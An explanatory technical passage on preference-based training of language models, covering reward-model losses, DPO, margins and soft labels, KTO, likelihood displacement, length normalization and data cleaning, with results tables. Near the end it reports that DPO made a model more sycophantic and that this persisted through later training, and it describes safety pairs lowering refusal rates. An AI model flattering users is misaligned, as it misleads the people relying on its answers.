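Here $r_w$ is the reward model's score for the preferred response (the winner), $r_l$ is its score for the rejected one (the loser), and the logarithm is natural. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of $r_w - r_l$ is the probability that a judge would choose the labeled winner. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

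DPO puts a different quantity, $q$, in place of each score:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big), \qquad q(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes $y$ in reply to $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how close training keeps the policy to that copy.

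Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from the goal of RLHF, which is a high score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

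The last term cancels in the difference, which leaves a ratio of probabilities. If the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write a response, that response has an implied score of $\beta$ times 0.69. DPO fits these implied scores to the labels the same way reward-model training fits explicit ones.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implied score difference of 1 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce this, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses have 200 tokens, it's enough to raise each token's probability by 2.5% in the preferred response and lower it by 2.5% in the rejected one.

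### How hard a wrong label pulls

Suppose a reward model scores response A one point above response B, and A is labeled the better response. The loss is 0.31. The update weight, which sets how strongly training pushes the two scores apart, is the probability the model gave to the opposite label, 0.27. If the label is reversed by mistake, the loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.73, and the update pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

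| Score of A minus score of B | Loss if the label favors A | Weight | Loss if the label favors B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A wrong label affects training most when the model is most confident of the right answer. When the model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, one reversed label has about as much effect as 55 correct ones. DPO weights pairs in the same way, using the implied scores. Developers can't simply remove this weighting, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without it could cause the policy to degenerate.

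Scattered mistakes do limited harm as long as correct labels outnumber them, because they shrink the score difference without reversing it. If 5% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, training settles at a difference of about 2.9 in the right direction. If 25% are wrong, it settles at about 1.1.

This calculation assumes that the model learns only what similar pairs have in common. A large model can also memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones, if it sees them often enough. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained its reward models for only one pass over the data because longer training could lead to overfitting.

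A large weight doesn't prove that a label is wrong. A correct label about something the model hasn't learned yet gets the same weight as a mistake, and the model has the most to learn from such correct labels.

### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators often record how much better one response is than the other, but according to Lambert, most developers train only on which one was preferred. Developers who keep the size of the preference can include it in the loss function in several ways.

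Llama 2's reward models used a margin term, $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l - m)$$

In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 beats one rated 2, so the margin $m$ is 3. If the reward model scores the winner only one point higher, the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin, and the weight is 0.88, compared with 0.27. Training keeps widening the gap between the scores until it is well over 3. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a version that multiplies the margin by a constant, since a point on the annotators' scale may not equal a point on the reward model's.

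*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because its improvements diminished as the amount of data grew.

A developer can instead multiply each pair's loss by the strength of its preference. With strengths of 1, 2 and 3, a pair labeled "much better" counts as if it appeared three times in the data. Unlike a margin, this doesn't require the scores to differ by any particular amount.

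Soft labels make a probability the target. If $p$ is the probability that A is better, the loss is

$$L = -p \log \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \text{sigmoid}(r_B - r_A)$$

With $p$ at 0.6 and a score difference of 1, the reward model gives A a probability of 0.73. This is higher than $p$, so training pulls the scores closer together. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found soft labels useful even on pairs with a strong preference. With plain labels, the training loss on those pairs fell quickly while the loss on held-out data rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss. A margin alone helped little on these pairs, because their scores already differed a lot, but combining it with soft labels worked particularly well.

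All these methods need a number for each preference, and annotators may use the numbers differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses only judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, even if they concern different prompts. The reward model's current score difference on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. The method treats that margin as fixed during each update, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

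The loss can also account for how reliable each annotator is. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a reliability value for each annotator. At a difference of 1, a reversed label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.73. A single value per annotator is crude, because the same person may judge recipes well and computer code badly.

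### Training on pairs compared with training on ratings

A reward model can also learn by regression, without pairs. It predicts the rating an annotator gave each response, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. Earlier comparisons of regression with training on pairs had usually used different data for each. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could compare them fairly because HelpSteer2-Preference has both ratings and direct preferences for the same responses. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in several ways and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs.

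| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five kinds of rating | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Pairs, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Pairs, margin term | 91.5 |
| Pairs, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then pairs with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best versions of the two approaches scored 0.3 points apart, a gap within chance on a test of this size. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairs and ratings matters less than using all the information the annotators gave. The plain loss, which ignored the strength of the preferences, scored lowest. The loss with a margin used that strength but scored no higher, because lower scores on mathematics and code offset its gain on safety questions.

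Regression scores stay close to the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The scores from the team's best model trained on pairs ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and are meaningful only when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt.

The team also tried the plain, margin and strength-weighted losses in DPO. The three policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the choice of loss made no measurable difference.

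Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model reached 57.6%. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either, because the policy trained on its own new responses and the reward model had learned from the ratings as well as the pairs. It is still consistent with Liu and colleagues' view that a separate reward model can work better when preference data are scarce or the assumptions behind the loss are wrong.

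### Learning from single responses

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains the policy on individual responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. *KTO* (2024) argues that these marks are cheaper, faster to collect and far more abundant than preferences. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

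*SLIME* (2026), which proposes another training method, restates the KTO loss for one response:

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(z)) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\text{sigmoid}(z) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad z = \beta(r - z_0)$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of the same probability ratio as in DPO, and $z_0$ is a reference point that reflects how far the policy has drifted overall. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable responses, so a developer with ten times as many undesirable ones can raise $\lambda_D$ to compensate.

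When a label strongly contradicts the policy, DPO makes a large update, but KTO makes almost none. With both constants at 1, KTO's update weight peaks at 0.25 when $z$ is 0 and falls to about 0.02 when $z$ is 4 or −4. This protects the policy from wrong marks, but the policy also tends to gain little from correct marks that are hard to learn. *KTO* suggests a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data if the policy learns too little.

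*KTO* reports results as good as DPO's or better with the same preference data split into single responses. Later comparisons are less favorable. In *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), DPO had higher average scores than KTO on all four datasets before any cleaning. KTO's main attraction is that it can use feedback that doesn't come in pairs.

### When both responses become less likely

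The DPO loss for a pair depends only on how likely the policy is to write the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Suppose the policy writes each with a probability of 0.20. If training lowers the preferred response to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01, the loss goes down, because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the policy ends up writing both less often, and other responses more often.

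In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest test, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell sharply, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

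A language model chooses the next token by comparing its internal state with a vector, or list of numbers, stored for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". What the two words share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels, and the remaining direction can match the vector for "Yes" better than the vector for "No". Delta learning relies on the same cancellation to keep a policy from copying the faults that two mediocre responses share, but in this example the developer wanted to keep what the two responses share.

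The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set. They always preferred a refusal to a harmful answer, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or both were harmful. For more than 70% of the prompts, both were refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the data was meant only to teach it to refuse. The rate for Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

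To find the pairs responsible, the researchers added up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response and measured how closely the two sums matched. In subsets of 512 pairs, the more similar the responses were by this measure, the more the probability of the preferred ones fell, though it rose for the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

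Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the least similar responses, after correcting for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a term that makes the policy imitate the preferred responses also prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less.

Razin and colleagues say displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training, where DPO clearly improves models. It is most dangerous when a policy already behaves well and both of its responses show the same good behavior, as happens in later rounds of iterative DPO. Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model, which suggests such pairs are of little use even where displacement isn't the concern.

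### Length in the DPO loss

The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can change the DPO loss more than a short one. If the policy raises the probability of every token by 2.5%, this sum grows by about 5 for a 200-token response and by about 10 for a 400-token one. When the preferred responses are usually longer, the policy can reduce the loss by favoring the kind of text that long answers contain.

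Length-normalized DPO, which the Allen Institute used for *Tulu 3*, divides each term by the number of tokens in the response:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Both responses in the example then contribute equally. The averages are much smaller than the sums, so $\beta$ has to be much larger.

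This removes the extra influence of long responses but not the pattern in the labels. If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs, the policy can still learn to write longer responses.

### What cleaning recovers

In the simulation by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, reversing nearly half the labels sharply lowered DPO's win rate. Real datasets give less direct evidence of the effect of label noise. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite tests on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. Reward models based on Llama 3 70B scored below 60% when trained on HH-RLHF and two other public datasets, and above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. Noisy labels are a likely cause of the gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

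Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then scored the resulting models' responses with a separate reward model. The table gives average scores for the methods that use AI judges or a committee of six public reward models.

| Treatment of doubtful pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
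|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse the label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| The whole committee disagrees: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

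Removing the pairs that most of the committee disagreed with worked best on every dataset. GPT-4o also compared responses directly, and on 65 to 77% of prompts it rated the policies trained on the cleaned data at least as good as those trained on the uncleaned data.

Removing pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label can't fix the pair. A similar problem arose in HH-RLHF when both responses were harmful. GPT-4o had to pick one, so about half the time it agreed with the label and the pair stayed in the data.

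The exact scores call for some caution, because some of the differences may come from unstable training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, removing the pairs that the whole committee rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing those pairs and others that most of the committee rejected raised it to 8.48. It's hard to see why removing only the first group would do so much harm when removing both helped.

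The results across training methods, datasets and models are more convincing. With eight training methods and four datasets, majority removal raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. With DPO and five starting models, it did so in 15 of 20. All five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, not on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. HelpSteer2's creators had already filtered its labels, so less noise was left to remove.

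Removing more pairs can lower the score. Yeh and Li also tried removing the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the lowest margins, according to reward models trained on the same dataset. They say such filters work best when they remove 20 to 30% of pairs. On UltraFeedback, though, each additional 10% removed lowered the average score, from 4.11 with no removal to 3.73 with 40%.

### Pairs that are too hard

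Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that even a correctly labeled pair can hurt training if the difference between its responses is too subtle for the model to learn. Models of several sizes and families learned to distinguish the responses in a similar order across pairs, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the pair itself.

Selective DPO splits the data in half, trains a policy on each half and measures that policy's loss on the other half. After three rounds with different splits, it keeps the pairs with the lowest average loss. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on UltraFeedback.

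| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| DPO, every label treated as 60% certain | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| DPO on the easiest half | 27.1 | 24.9 |

Correcting or softening the labels barely helped, while dropping the harder half of the pairs helped a lot. On a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help either. Gao and colleagues conclude that wrong labels aren't the main problem. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on increasing shares of the smaller dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The share that worked best rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model, as expected if difficulty depends on what a model can learn.

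The evidence rules out reversed labels on most of the hard pairs, but the pairs could still be a mixture. If a third of the labels were wrong, a third were correct and a third were toss-ups, reversing them all would gain nothing, while removing all the pairs could still help. Yeh and Li's finding that removal beats reversal fits a mixture as well as it fits the explanation that the pairs are hard.

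Selective DPO may filter out correctly labeled pairs that the model should learn from, and the win rates may not show this. A pair counts as hard when it contradicts what the policy learned from the rest of the data. If longer responses usually win, a pair in which the short answer is rightly preferred will look hard, and the filter will tend to drop it. These are the pairs that teach a model not to confuse length with quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their policies tend to favor longer responses, which they attribute to a possible bias in the data.

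### Preference pairs alongside checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems avoids most of these difficulties with labels, so a developer might ask whether it makes preference pairs unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think 7B, the version that reasons at length, with preference pairs alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with both. The averages below cover ten benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA tests difficult science questions.

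| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so each stage contributed gains that the other did not. DPO lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, but reinforcement learning raised it by more than DPO had lowered it. Each score comes from a single run with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and longer training might change how much each stage contributes. About a fifth of the prompts in the team's final mix for reinforcement learning were general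 chat, which an AI judge scored, so not all the rewards came from checkable answers.

Training on pairs with DPO seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only making it more consistent at problems it could already solve on some attempts. When the team gave the models up to 32 tries at each AIME problem, the model trained with DPO still solved more problems than the model without DPO. This also gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reward, since it can reward only those the model finds.

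The effects of DPO and reinforcement learning differed more in the larger Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. DPO raised its AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, DPO raised its score from 42.2 to 69.7, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8.

Later training doesn't necessarily fix problems that the pairs introduce. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning.

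The same pairs can also fail with another model for reasons unrelated to their labels. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the pairs made for Olmo 3 Think 7B. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. At first, DPO lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. Two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts had been left on, with settings meant for the faster changes of earlier training, and DPO changed the main expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanisms off, DPO changed it for 5% of tokens and improved the model's responses without harming its reasoning.
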